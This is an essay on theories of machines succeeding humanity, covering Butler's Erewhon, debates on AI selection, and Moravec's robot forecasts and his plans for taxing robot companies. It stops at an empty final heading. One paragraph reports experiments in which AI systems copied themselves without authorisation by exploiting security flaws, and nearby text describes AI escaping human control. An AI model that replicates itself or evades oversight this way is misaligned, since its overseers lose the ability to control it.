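# Accounts of how machines could succeed humanity

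## What machine succession means, and Samuel Butler's first statement of it

Machine succession is the prospect of machines replacing humanity as the main bearers of civilisation, whether or not people still exist. Samuel Butler, an English writer who was then farming sheep in New Zealand, set out the idea in 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. Roboticists, economists and philosophers have since reached versions of it through different arguments. Some expect people to end up rich and idle, others expect them to die, and a few think succession would be good.

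Part of that disagreement is real, but the rest comes from treating four different outcomes as one: people may become unnecessary for work, lose influence, die out, or turn into machines themselves.

### Four outcomes

Obsolescence is the condition in which machines do everything that anyone needs people for, at least as well and as cheaply. Discussions of it usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people do. AGI alone would not make people obsolete, because a hospital would keep its nurses if machines that could do their job cost ten times as much. An economist would look for obsolescence in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work. Full obsolescence would push it from, say, 60% towards zero, even while total income grew. People could become obsolete in this sense without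 losing their lives or their political say. For example, no employer needs a retired couple with a pension fund, but they still own shares and vote.

Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes. It can happen to people who are alive, comfortable and hard at work. Planters in the American South depended on the work of enslaved field hands, but that work gave the field hands no power over the plantation. If machines are in control, much depends on alignment, the degree to which an AI system or an institution does what people want. Someone who hands every decision to a well-aligned system gives up control but still gets roughly the results they would have chosen, as long as the system stays aligned.

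Extinction is the death of everyone. Current fears centre on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every mental task, but people could die out without it, and without first becoming useless or powerless. Suppose an automated laboratory accidentally releases a lethal virus while people still hold every job and every public office. Humanity would be gone within months. If the machines still needed human mechanics, they would soon stop too, and so would not have succeeded humanity.

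In a transformation, people become machines. The route writers discuss most is emulation, a computer simulation of a particular human brain that, if it worked, would think and remember as that person did. The roboticist Hans Moravec went further and imagined former humans who leave Earth and redesign themselves freely. Whether such a being is a survivor or a replacement depends on what makes someone the same person over time, so readers who agree on every fact of such a story can still disagree about whether humanity survived.

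### Butler's letter of 1863

Four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Butler applied Darwin's way of thinking to machines. His letter treats the lever as the common ancestor of all machinery and compares it with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. He argued that animals and plants had barely changed in the time machines took to develop from one to the other. He thought the pocket watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He also noted that some machines carried useless parts left over from an older design, much as animals carry rudimentary organs. He wrote that "subservience to the use of man" does among machines what natural selection does among animals. People keep and copy the designs that serve them and drop the rest.

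From this he concluded that people were building their own successors as the ruling power on Earth. He saw that the argument had a gap, because machines do not breed. They would depend on people for "the continuance of their species" until they acquired something like reproductive organs, which he could hardly imagine. But he pointed out that people had every interest in developing such organs, and that machines were already helping to make machines.

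Butler expected no massacre, because people and machines would depend on each other. People would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live better as domestic animals than they had in the wild. The machines would still need people to build, stoke and repair them, and to dispose of the worn-out ones. If humanity vanished, he thought, the machines would be as badly off as people would be without their livestock, or worse. Of the four outcomes, Butler predicted only disempowerment, with people still fully employed.

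Butler ends the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. If anyone objects that society can no longer manage without machines, he replies, then humanity's servitude has already begun. The reply is clever, but it equates dependence on machines with rule by them. A city cannot shut down its waterworks for a month, yet the waterworks do not govern the city. Butler needed more argument to get from dependence to rule, and he supplied some of it nine years later.

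### "The Book of the Machines"

In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country whose people destroyed their advanced machinery long ago. Three chapters are his translation of the treatise that persuaded them to do so.

The treatise also argues that machines could become conscious. An observer who saw the Earth as a hot ball of rock might have sworn that consciousness could never come out of it, and would have been wrong. In the same way, the fact that present machines show little consciousness proves little about later ones. The treatise then gives the example of a potato in a dark cellar, which sends its shoots straight towards the window as though it knew what it wanted. If that behaviour shows a trace of consciousness, the higher machines have traces of it too. If it does not, then conscious human beings descend from things that had none, and conscious machines could likewise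 descend from unconscious ones.

The author fears no existing machine, but he does fear "the extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are changing. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, compares this with what machines have done in the last thousand, and asks where another twenty million would take them. This extrapolation has no unit of measurement, and a fast start does not show how far a process will run. His smaller example is more convincing. When one locomotive whistles and another backs away, the warning has passed through a driver's ears, and he asks whether machines will one day no longer need a driver to hear it.

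The treatise goes further than the letter on how machines reproduce. Butler's Erewhonian answers the objection that machines multiply only because people make them do so by comparing them to the many plants that insects cause to multiply. Nobody, he argues, denies that the red clover has a reproductive system just because only the humble bee can fertilise it, and people play the bee's role for the steam engine. A harder objection is that machines do not produce their own kind, since thimbles are made by machines and never by other thimbles. He answers that a complicated machine resembles a society more than a single animal, and that each of its parts has a separate line of descent.

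The treatise also repairs the weak step in the letter. Its author estimates that humanity would be extinct in six weeks if every tool and scrap of clothing disappeared at once. People cannot simply choose to use less machinery, because they compete with one another. Machines cannot struggle among themselves as animals do, so people struggle on their behalf, and anyone who stops improving his machines falls behind neighbours who carry on. The change would be too gradual to provoke a fight at any point. The author expects that most people would accept any arrangement that fed and clothed them better for less money. Butler's argument requires only that each person has a good reason to rely on machines a little more, not that machines wish to rule.

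### Machines as extra limbs

A second Erewhonian philosopher answers that machines are limbs outside the body, not a rival race. On this view, destroying them would be self-mutilation. A man who digs with a spade has lengthened his forearm, he argues, and a man who writes in a pocket-book has extended his memory. Other animals' limbs are all attached to their bodies, but man is a "machinate mammal" who also has detached ones.

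The reply that machines are extra limbs is strong when applied to the steam engine, just as it is for a spade, which has no wants and does nothing when left on the ground. The reply weakens as the human share of the work shrinks, because a machine that chose its own tasks while its owner slept would be hard to call an arm. Even the reply's defender worries that people who rely on such limbs will let their natural bodies decay until little remains except a soul and its mechanism. By then he is describing a transformation of human beings rather than the addition of limbs.

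Two biologists, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, have revived something close to his view. They speculate that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", as two microbes did when they merged into the first complex cell, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology reports in *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. Such a merger can leave one partner as an organ of the other. Mitochondria, which descend from one of those microbes, can no longer live outside the cell.

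In the novel, the philosopher who argues that machines are extra human limbs loses the debate. The Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, a cutoff they agree on after a long dispute over whether to spare a mangle popular with washerwomen.

### How seriously Butler meant it

By his own account, Samuel Butler was not very serious about machine succession. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the machine chapters of *Erewhon* an "obviously absurd theory" that he had first developed "for mere fun". He wanted to show how a little ingenuity could make nonsense plausible, and his hidden target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which defended Christianity by arguing from parallels with nature. In his preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he described the chapters as an example of the "specious misuse of analogy".

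This may not settle what Butler thought, because he was writing to a man he revered and feared he had offended. He had also rewritten the piece twice between 1863 and 1872, which suggests it was more than a joke. In 1901 he recalled that a second early article, which looked at machines "from a different point of view" and contained the argument about limbs, had led him to the theory of heredity and habit he published in 1877 and still held. So he built on the argument that his Erewhonians reject, although the one he laughed off had made him famous. His intentions do not settle whether the argument he laughed off works, but his own diagnosis of it is a good place to start, because the argument depends on one analogy.

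### Human choice and natural selection

An engineer compares this year's engines with last year's and decides which sort to build, whereas a bee visits clover for the nectar, without comparing plants or choosing which sort the field should have. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, explains why this difference matters. The paper starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. Products on a market meet all three, since models differ, some sell better, and new ones descend from old ones. In this minimal sense, Butler was right that machines undergo selection.

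But Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, and the results depend on it. In the wild, selection tends to favour animals that look after themselves and fight for resources. Under domestication, where people control breeding, it has often favoured the opposite traits. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, and the breed grows meeker. By this test Butler had the roles reversed, because the machines are the livestock as long as people decide which ones get built. That does not make them harmless, as Boudry and Friederich point out. People also breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality, in which case the danger would come from what the people doing the selecting want.

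The same contrast undercuts Butler's best evidence, the speed of machine development that alarmed him. Animals inherit from their parents and change by small steps, whereas engineers redesign whole systems at once and borrow from competitors. AI systems could even pass on what they have learned, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes. Machines develop faster than animals because people design them, so their speed counts against the idea that they evolve as animals do.

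The best defence of Butler appeals to competition. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks rejects the distinction between artificial and natural selection because developers select what competition forces on them, not what they would ideally like. Boudry and Friederich answer that airlines and nuclear power are competitive industries too, and both became safer because customers and regulators demanded it. They admit that AI has far more uses than a reactor and is harder to understand. Their examples also differ from Butler's scenario because the failures are visible. When a plane crashes, people can punish the airline. Nobody can point to the day a society came to depend too much on its machines, so buyers and regulators are unlikely to select against that dependence.

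The difference would disappear if machines copied themselves without anyone deciding that they should. *Evolvable AI* (2026), by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry agrees that ecosystem scenarios would be dangerous, and in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* he grants that some AI systems will plausibly escape into one someday. He expects a long contest with no final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

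The two sides disagree about how near this is. Müller and colleagues, in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting security flaws. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but it is a crude form of the reproduction that Butler's machines lacked. They add that breeding can fail even under human control, because developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss a rare catastrophic fault. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a breeder who misjudged a dog ended up with one bad dog, while the objection concerned faults on a much larger scale.

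As long as people choose which machines to build, selection therefore gives machines a drive to dominate only if people choose that trait. Butler's account of dependence still holds, because it rests on competition between people and does not require machines to evolve.

### Four questions for the later accounts

Those who wrote after Butler disagree with him, and with one another, on four questions.

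In Butler's account, machines succeed humanity because people seek convenience, and rivalry strengthens that motive. Others have emphasized cheap computing, firms' profits, or a machine's pursuit of its own goals.

What happens to people? Butler keeps them alive, busy and well fed, under new management.

In Butler's 1863 letter, the machines carry on humanity's virtues without its vices. They feel no avarice, jealousy or guilty conscience, and exist in "a state of perpetual calm". Butler never explains how they would acquire this character. Selection for usefulness might produce an obedient machine, but it gives no reason to expect a virtuous one, or one that feels anything at all.

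And does the author welcome it? Butler calls the machines "glorious creatures" and proposes to smash every one of them.

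## Moravec's forecast of robots that match people, checked against 2026

Hans Moravec, of the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, measured the progress of machines by the number of instructions a computer carries out each second, whereas Butler had extrapolated it without a unit. In the early 1970s Moravec was trying to make computers see in depth through cameras, and the mainframes of the day were far too slow. He thought AI researchers needed more computing power, though the orthodox view was that existing hardware was adequate. John McCarthy, his adviser and one of the founders of the field, thought researchers lacked theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that they needed two Newtons and three Einsteins, as Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). Moravec tried to work out how much computing power they would need.

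### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movements in each of about a million small patches of the image, about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

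In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing power at ten trillion operations a second, ten thousand times his figure for the retina. By the end of the decade he had raised the estimate to 100 trillion by changing only the multiplier. He had first scaled by the number of neurons, but neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, so he switched to volume or weight. In *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote that the retina's processing circuitry weighs 0.02 grams and the brain 1,500 grams, a ratio of 75,000. That gives 75 trillion instructions a second, which he rounded up. He argued that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so a gram of nerve tissue should do roughly the same amount of computing however many cells it contains.

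This scaling is the weakest part of the method. When Moravec set out the argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is unusually regular and flat, and that the densely wired cortex might do far more computation. Sandberg estimated the brain's power at one to ten trillion instructions a second by counting neurons, and at 10,000 trillion by counting the signals that pass between groups of neurons. Moravec's estimate falls within this ten-thousandfold range. Such uncertainty affects this forecast less than it would most others, because computing power was doubling every year or two. About 13 doublings cover the whole range, and a tenfold error moves the date by three to seven years.

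Moravec had one cross-check on his figure for the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did as much chess computation as a 3,000,000-MIPS computer could, a thirtieth of that figure. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction, so the agreement is weak support for the figure.

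Moravec estimated when robots would match people by extending the fall in hardware prices. For most of the twentieth century, the computing power a given sum could buy had grown a thousandfold every twenty years, and in the 1980s and 1990s it grew faster. Price mattered to him because a machine with human abilities makes economic sense only when it costs less than a human. He pointed out that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He therefore looked for the date when a machine brain would cost about $1,000, and predicted that home computers would reach the required 100 trillion instructions a second before 2030.

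To get from a date for the hardware to a date for the robots, Moravec had to assume that abilities follow computing power. His evidence came from the history of AI. Progress was slow from 1960 to 1990, when the computers that ran AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS because researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Then the power available began to double every year. Mobile robots, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, were driving across the country by the late 1990s.

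The economist Robin Hanson replied, in comments published with Moravec's essay, that researchers already thought a lack of computing power was holding back chess, vision and speech recognition. He said other researchers had picked problems that they thought required more knowledge, which faster chips would not supply. Moravec answered that intuition needs both computing power and knowledge, but that in practice computing power was "the pacing factor for AI".

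The later history of language models mostly supports Moravec's view. Knowledge was a separate requirement, as Hanson suspected, but developers did not have to write it in by hand. They trained ever larger models on ever more text, which took enormous computing power. Moravec had described this arrangement in 1998, with big computers at the factory learning from large training sets and the makers copying the results into many smaller machines.

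### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected robots to retrace the evolution of animal minds, gaining a new ability with each large increase in computing power. The table gives his schedule from *The Age of Robots*, along with the computing power he estimated each stage would need, first in 1993 and again in 1999, after he revised his estimate for the brain.

| Period | MIPS (1993) | MIPS (1999) | Comparable animal | What the robots add |
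|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Reptile | General movement, perception and handling of objects |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Small mammal | Learning from success and failure |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | Monkey | Simulating the world before acting |
| 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

In 1993, Moravec called a robot with 3,000,000 MIPS "human-class", although in the same essay he put the human brain at the equivalent of 10,000,000 MIPS. His 1999 figures resolve this inconsistency.

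Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) illustrates the use of these abilities with a robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef for a Stroganoff. A robot of the 2000s would continue until its owner found it another place to work or the software company sent a fix. A robot of the 2010s would have several ways to do each step, and each collision would make it less likely to repeat the one it had just used, so in time it would chop with the other hand. A robot of the 2020s would cook the meal many times in simulation, bang its elbow there, and get the real dinner right at the first attempt.

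By the 2030s a robot would also reason about what it simulated. If someone mentioned that the bath was running, the robot would work out that the bath was going to overflow, and it would go to turn off the tap.

### Why reasoning is easier than seeing

Moravec's schedule puts reasoning last, even though he is best known for observing that it is easier to make machines reason than to make them see and move, which researchers call Moravec's paradox. By 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. But when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers a few years later, even the best programs needed hours to find and lift a handful of blocks. Many attempts failed, and a six-month-old baby would have done far better.

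In 1991 Moravec roughly estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving through the real world.

Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Over hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw badly or moved clumsily died, which left large parts of the brain very well organised for seeing and moving. People do not notice this skill because everyone has it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people find chess difficult because, in absolute terms, they are not very good at such reasoning.

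Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that advancing computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic, in the lowlands, was already under water, and by 1998 the flood had just reached the foothills of chess and theorem-proving. He expected the water to cover the peaks of movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction in another half century.

So Moravec did expect programs to reason well long before 2030. He put reasoning last because he thought reasoning programs would be of limited use until robots could supply them with facts. The programs of his day worked from small amounts of clean information that people had prepared, and they had no common sense. A medical program, for example, might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. A robot that kept a running simulation of its surroundings could supply a reasoning program with such facts as whether there was a knife on the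 counter or whether the person in the room was angry. Moravec therefore bet that robotics would make the fastest progress on the hardest problems in AI, and that machines would understand language more deeply once they could draw on a robot's experience of the world.

### The hardware arrived on time

Moravec's price forecast has held up very well. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card that performs about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Its list price was $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. Moravec's benchmark in 1999 was a $1,600 laptop that ran at a little over 500 MIPS. The increase from the laptop to the card is about 18 doublings, or one every year and a half. That is slower than the yearly doubling he saw in the 1990s but fast enough to meet his date.

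The comparison slightly favors Moravec's forecast. A graphics card reaches that speed only on work that splits into thousands of identical calculations, and it needs the rest of a computer to run. Sandberg warned in 1998 that MIPS is a poor way to compare machines of very different design. But even at a tenth of its rated speed, the card would have three times the power that the 1993 schedule set for the human-class robots of the 2030s.

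*Rise of the Robots* rests on Moravec's assumption that computing power leads to human abilities. He wrote that this assumption would be wrong if computers matched the brain's computing power and robots still lacked some human or animal skill. Scientists would then have to look for whatever brains have that computers lack.

### How far reasoning has come

Computers can now do difficult reasoning. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues note in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) that AI systems have performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, and have contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. For more ordinary work, the most widely used measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people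 on a set of tasks, mainly in software, then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half of the time. A five-hour horizon means that the model succeeds half of the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however quickly the model does them.

Cotra recalled in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the longest horizon METR had measured at the start of 2026 was about five hours, and that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was still rapid and was getting harder to measure.

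The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. Cotra gave an estimate of about 12 hours for one model released early in the year. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

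Increasing the length of tasks AI can do by the same factor isn't always equally hard, either. Fithian found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

A more damaging objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave a task length of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work, which therefore comes to about 12 minutes. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from another index of AI ability, not from a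 METR measurement, so part of the gap may come from the conversion, though only a very large error could explain all of it.

METR's newer tasks include designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff judged none of the models' evaluations useful, and the models scored arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

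### Seeing and handling

AI models are still weak at vision, as Moravec would have predicted. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores do not show how often models misread pictures in everyday use.

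The AI company Elorian published harder examples in *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). One pairs a photograph of horses pulling ploughs with the question of whether the chains are bearing the load. The chains are taut, but three leading models each answered on all three attempts that they were slack. Elorian picked its examples to make a point, but a robot that could not tell a taut chain from a slack one would be dangerous on a farm.

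Robots also have to work reliably for much longer than chatbots do. Moravec recalled that customers in the 1990s sent back robots that had worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. The customers wanted six months without trouble. Leading models are not close to that standard even on easy questions. When Kelly and colleagues required a right answer on every repeated attempt and every close variant of a question, the average for the top five models fell to 86%. An office worker who gets a bad answer can ask again, but asking again can't undo a physical accident, such as a robot dropping a baby.

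Driving shows how long the last few per cent of automating a task can take. In 1995 Navlab V, a vehicle from Moravec's institute, steered itself for more than 95% of a trip across the United States, using a 25-MIPS laptop. The public could first hail a car with nobody at the wheel in 2020, when Waymo opened its service in Phoenix. A household robot's job is harder than driving because it has to pick objects up rather than just avoid them.

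Moravec expected that by 2010 robots as big as people would be dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish. Small robot vacuum cleaners, which he also predicted, were on sale by then, but the larger machines were not. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid household robot, and arranged for its staff to steer it remotely through chores it had not learned. Moravec had expected robots by that time to rehearse whole dinners in simulation before making them.

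### Evolution or easy marking

Moravec's paradox therefore describes 2026 fairly well, but his evolutionary explanation accounts for only part of it. Machines are worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. His explanation implies that they should be good at it, because nobody judged such arguments until a few thousand years ago, too recently for evolution to have made people good at it.

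A rival explanation, based on how models are trained, fits that result better. Recent gains have come largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and developers' software rewards the attempts that succeed. This works best where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the speed-up it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. A computer can check thousands of attempted proofs in the time a robot takes to fold one shirt, and a robot can break things when it fails.

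But easy marking does not explain why models get the coffee mug question wrong, since the answer is a number that any computer can check. Moravec's account can explain this failure. Both causes are probably at work, and both probably hold back machines in physical labour, which depends on old skills of sight and touch and is also slow to mark.

A shortage of training data probably adds to the difficulty. Developers could train on the vast amount of knowledge people had written down, but there was no comparable record of physical experience, such as how it feels to grip a wet plate. Moravec foresaw this too, and wrote that robot makers would have to collect everyday physical experience systematically from working robots. If the shortage of data is the main obstacle, the fact that robots have lagged behind hardware does not show that brains have something computers lack.

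### When the office goes before the kitchen

In Moravec's scenario, machines take over physical work first, in factories and warehouses and later in homes, and only the reasoning robots of the 2030s can run a company or do research. That order now looks wrong, because programs without bodies already write software and prove theorems. Machines may take over much of the work in offices and laboratories while people still do physical jobs such as cleaning.

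If software can do most mental work before robots can do most manual work, full obsolescence would come later, because plumbers would keep their jobs longer than programmers. But people could be disempowered sooner. If software plans the work and people carry it out, they have jobs but little say, which is close to Butler's picture of people stoking and repairing the machines that rule them. Moravec's order would have given more warning, because everyone would have seen robots in the streets for decades before any could manage a firm.

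The physical stages might also take less time than Moravec allowed. In *Rise of the Robots*, the robot scientists arrive last and go on to make most of the discoveries that science will have made by 2050. If machine researchers arrive before capable robots, they can work on the robots. AI is already speeding up research on AI itself, but robotics has delays that thinking alone can't remove. Somebody has to build the factories, and the robots have to practise with real objects, such as plates, in real time.

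## Moravec's robot companies and the machines that leave Earth

Once robots can do everyone's job, a society has to decide who owns them, who supports the people they replace and who keeps them under control. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described a future in which machines, humanity's "artificial progeny", had swept the human race away. He worked out the steps leading to that future in *The Age of Robots* and revised them in *Robot* (1999). In *We, robots?*, a review of *Robot*, Dewdney (1999) found him more bureaucratic than before, though all his regulations were meant to get superintelligent machines off the Earth.

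Moravec meant the scenario as a forecast. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview, Platt reports that Moravec thought it at least 50% probable. In the forecast, the pensions come in the first half of this century, companies without staff by about 2050, and the machines' independent life in space after 2100. In the preface to *Robot*, Moravec (1998) warned that his timescale was probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run.

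### Money that does not come back

Moravec starts from the industrial revolution, when machines ruined people who had worked at home and too many of them competed for too few factory jobs. Over time, shorter hours spread the work among more people and pushed wages up again. He does not think this remedy would work against robots, because the working day would have to shrink almost to nothing before everyone had a job.

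People would move into services instead, and in time almost all of them would work to amuse one another while robots grew the food and made the goods. But a service economy needs customers from outside it. Today a farm worker pays a barber, and the barber spends the money on food. When a robot takes over the farm work, the barber still has to buy food, but the robot doesn't buy haircuts. Money accumulates in the robot industries and runs short everywhere else. In what Moravec calls the "ridiculous extreme", robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford.

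He adds that the owners of farms and factories could still pay people for services such as haircuts. The result would be something like a feudal estate, with a few rich families and many workers hoping to sell them services. Moravec expected the workers to vote to end this arrangement.

The warehouses would never fill, since a company stops making what it cannot sell. It could also turn to other buyers, for example by making machine parts for other robot companies. Moravec assumes that the companies will earn most of their income from human customers, and much of people's bargaining power in his scenario depends on that.

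He also thought the process had already begun. He told Platt that unemployment in Europe had reached about 15% and would essentially never fall again. The European Union's rate was nearer 11%, and by 2025 it had fallen to about 6%.

Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, disputed the order in which jobs would go. Moravec pictured the workforce as a triangle. Robots would enter at the broad base of low-paid work and push people upwards until the last of them left through the top. Case replied that automation was removing the middle, the jobs of managers and skilled production workers, and leaving jobs that were too complex for machines or not worth building a machine for. He still expected machines to take both kinds in the end. The order could matter a good deal because Moravec's remedy needs a majority to vote for it, and a cleaner who still has a job may not want to tax her employer to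 support unemployed managers.

### A pension from birth

In the early 1980s James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, proposed supporting people by giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Most people would live on the dividends, and anyone who squandered the stock could work for somebody else.

Moravec thought the United States could get a similar result by expanding social security. The system already moved money from workers to retired people, and he expected it to need extra funding from general taxes once the baby boomers retired. Congress could draw more and more of that funding from taxes on robot companies while lowering the retirement age, eventually to birth.

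In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Blair asked whether labour-saving machines ever deliver the better life they promise. Moravec answered that trade unions had once shared out the gains by sharing out the work, but that this solution no longer worked. Despite his "free-market reflexes", he saw redistribution as the only answer left, because no incentive could make a person work hard enough to compete with the machines.

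IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* supports Albus's position. It acknowledges that governments could tax robot owners and share out the proceeds, but finds no sign that societies are moving that way, and concludes that workers need to own part of the machinery. Ownership also has an advantage over a pension if a company relocates. Shareholders in Ohio would still get dividends from a company that moved to the Sahara, even though Ohio could no longer tax its factory.

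By 1999, however, Moravec doubted that ownership would last. According to Dewdney, *Robot* predicts the end of capitalism within a century, because companies that spend money on their owners will lose to companies that do not. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of the same book, describes the automated corporations as owned "only nominally" by people. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) makes a similar argument, starting with hedge funds. Their managers get rich by skimming money off the top, so an automated fund that skimmed nothing would have an advantage. If labour and management were automated as well, the result would be robot companies with robot workers and robot owners.

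Paying people would slow a company's growth. Suppose two companies of equal size can each grow by 10% a year, but one pays its owners enough to cut its growth to 7%. After 50 years, it is 29 times its original size and its rival is 117 times. The owners are far richer than when they started, but their company is only a quarter as big as its rival. Companies that pay people can still grow, but they become a smaller and smaller share of the economy.

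A tax slows a company's growth just as a dividend does, so Moravec's argument against owners also applies to his pensioners, unless every company has to pay the tax.

### Communities that compete for companies

In Moravec's scenario, many companies could avoid the tax by moving. He expected big cities to empty and large countries to lose importance as people scattered into small communities with their own customs and beliefs, which he called tribes. Each tribe would tax companies and share out the money, but the companies would operate worldwide and leave tribes that taxed too heavily. Moravec compared such tribes to earlier ones that had taken too much from their land, and thought they would learn to expect less.

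The comparison with land leaves out competition between tribes. A tribe can keep its deer by hunting modestly, but even if it taxes its companies modestly, it can lose them to a neighbour with lower taxes, which can then lose them to one with lower taxes still.

Robots would make this race harder to stop. A company today may accept high taxes because it needs a city's engineers, but Moravec's companies need no trained population. He even suggested that poor countries could catch up by offering these companies land and raw materials with lower taxes, which is how such a race begins. Case was gloomier about the poor countries, expecting cheap labour, the only advantage most of them had, to lose its value and factories to move back to the rich markets they served.

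A community might tax sales instead of factories, because a company that leaves cannot take its customers with it. But in this scenario the customers live on the pension, so a sales tax recovers only part of what the community pays out. If a community pays its members $100 million and they spend all of it, a 30% sales tax brings back $30 million. The other $70 million for next year's pension has to come from dividends or from something that cannot leave, such as land or minerals.

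Moravec saw that the communities would have to cooperate. He told Blair that the plan needed "a little bit of human collusion", and proposed international rules, perhaps run by something like the World Bank, that would make a robot company pay tax to the people of any country where it settled. In a similar effort, more than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, but in January 2026 they exempted American groups from much of it. Such agreements could sustain a modest pension, but that would depend on nearly every community turning down a deal that would make it rich.

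### Companies with the law built in

Corporations can already own property and make contracts, but Moravec points out that they have no right to life. A court can dissolve them, and a better competitor can put them out of business. He expected the same rules to apply to companies with no people in them, and only humans would vote. He had few qualms about keeping very intelligent machines in what he called "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build a robot to enjoy it, as evolution built worker ants.

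Moravec wanted to control robot companies' goals as well as punish companies with fines and dissolution after they did harm. A robot company's mind would combine a very powerful planner, which simulates possible actions, with a much simpler set of modules that score the outcomes as good or bad. Lawmakers would put something like the whole of corporate law, including human rights and anti-trust rules, into the scoring modules, with weights to settle conflicts between the rules.

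If the planner found that the cheapest way to dispose of a solvent was to pour it into a river, the scoring modules would rate that outcome so low that a more expensive plan would score higher, even if no inspector was watching. Moravec thought such companies would have no desire to cheat and would be "happy to die" to stay within the law. He admitted that they might find creative interpretations of the law, and allowed for a period of tuning to make them follow its spirit.

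AI developers today train a single network instead of building two such parts. They reward the behaviour they want, and any respect for law the network acquires is spread through billions of numbers. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution, the nearest thing to Moravec's scheme, but nobody can inspect a model to confirm that it contains a particular clause.

### AI in charge of a shop

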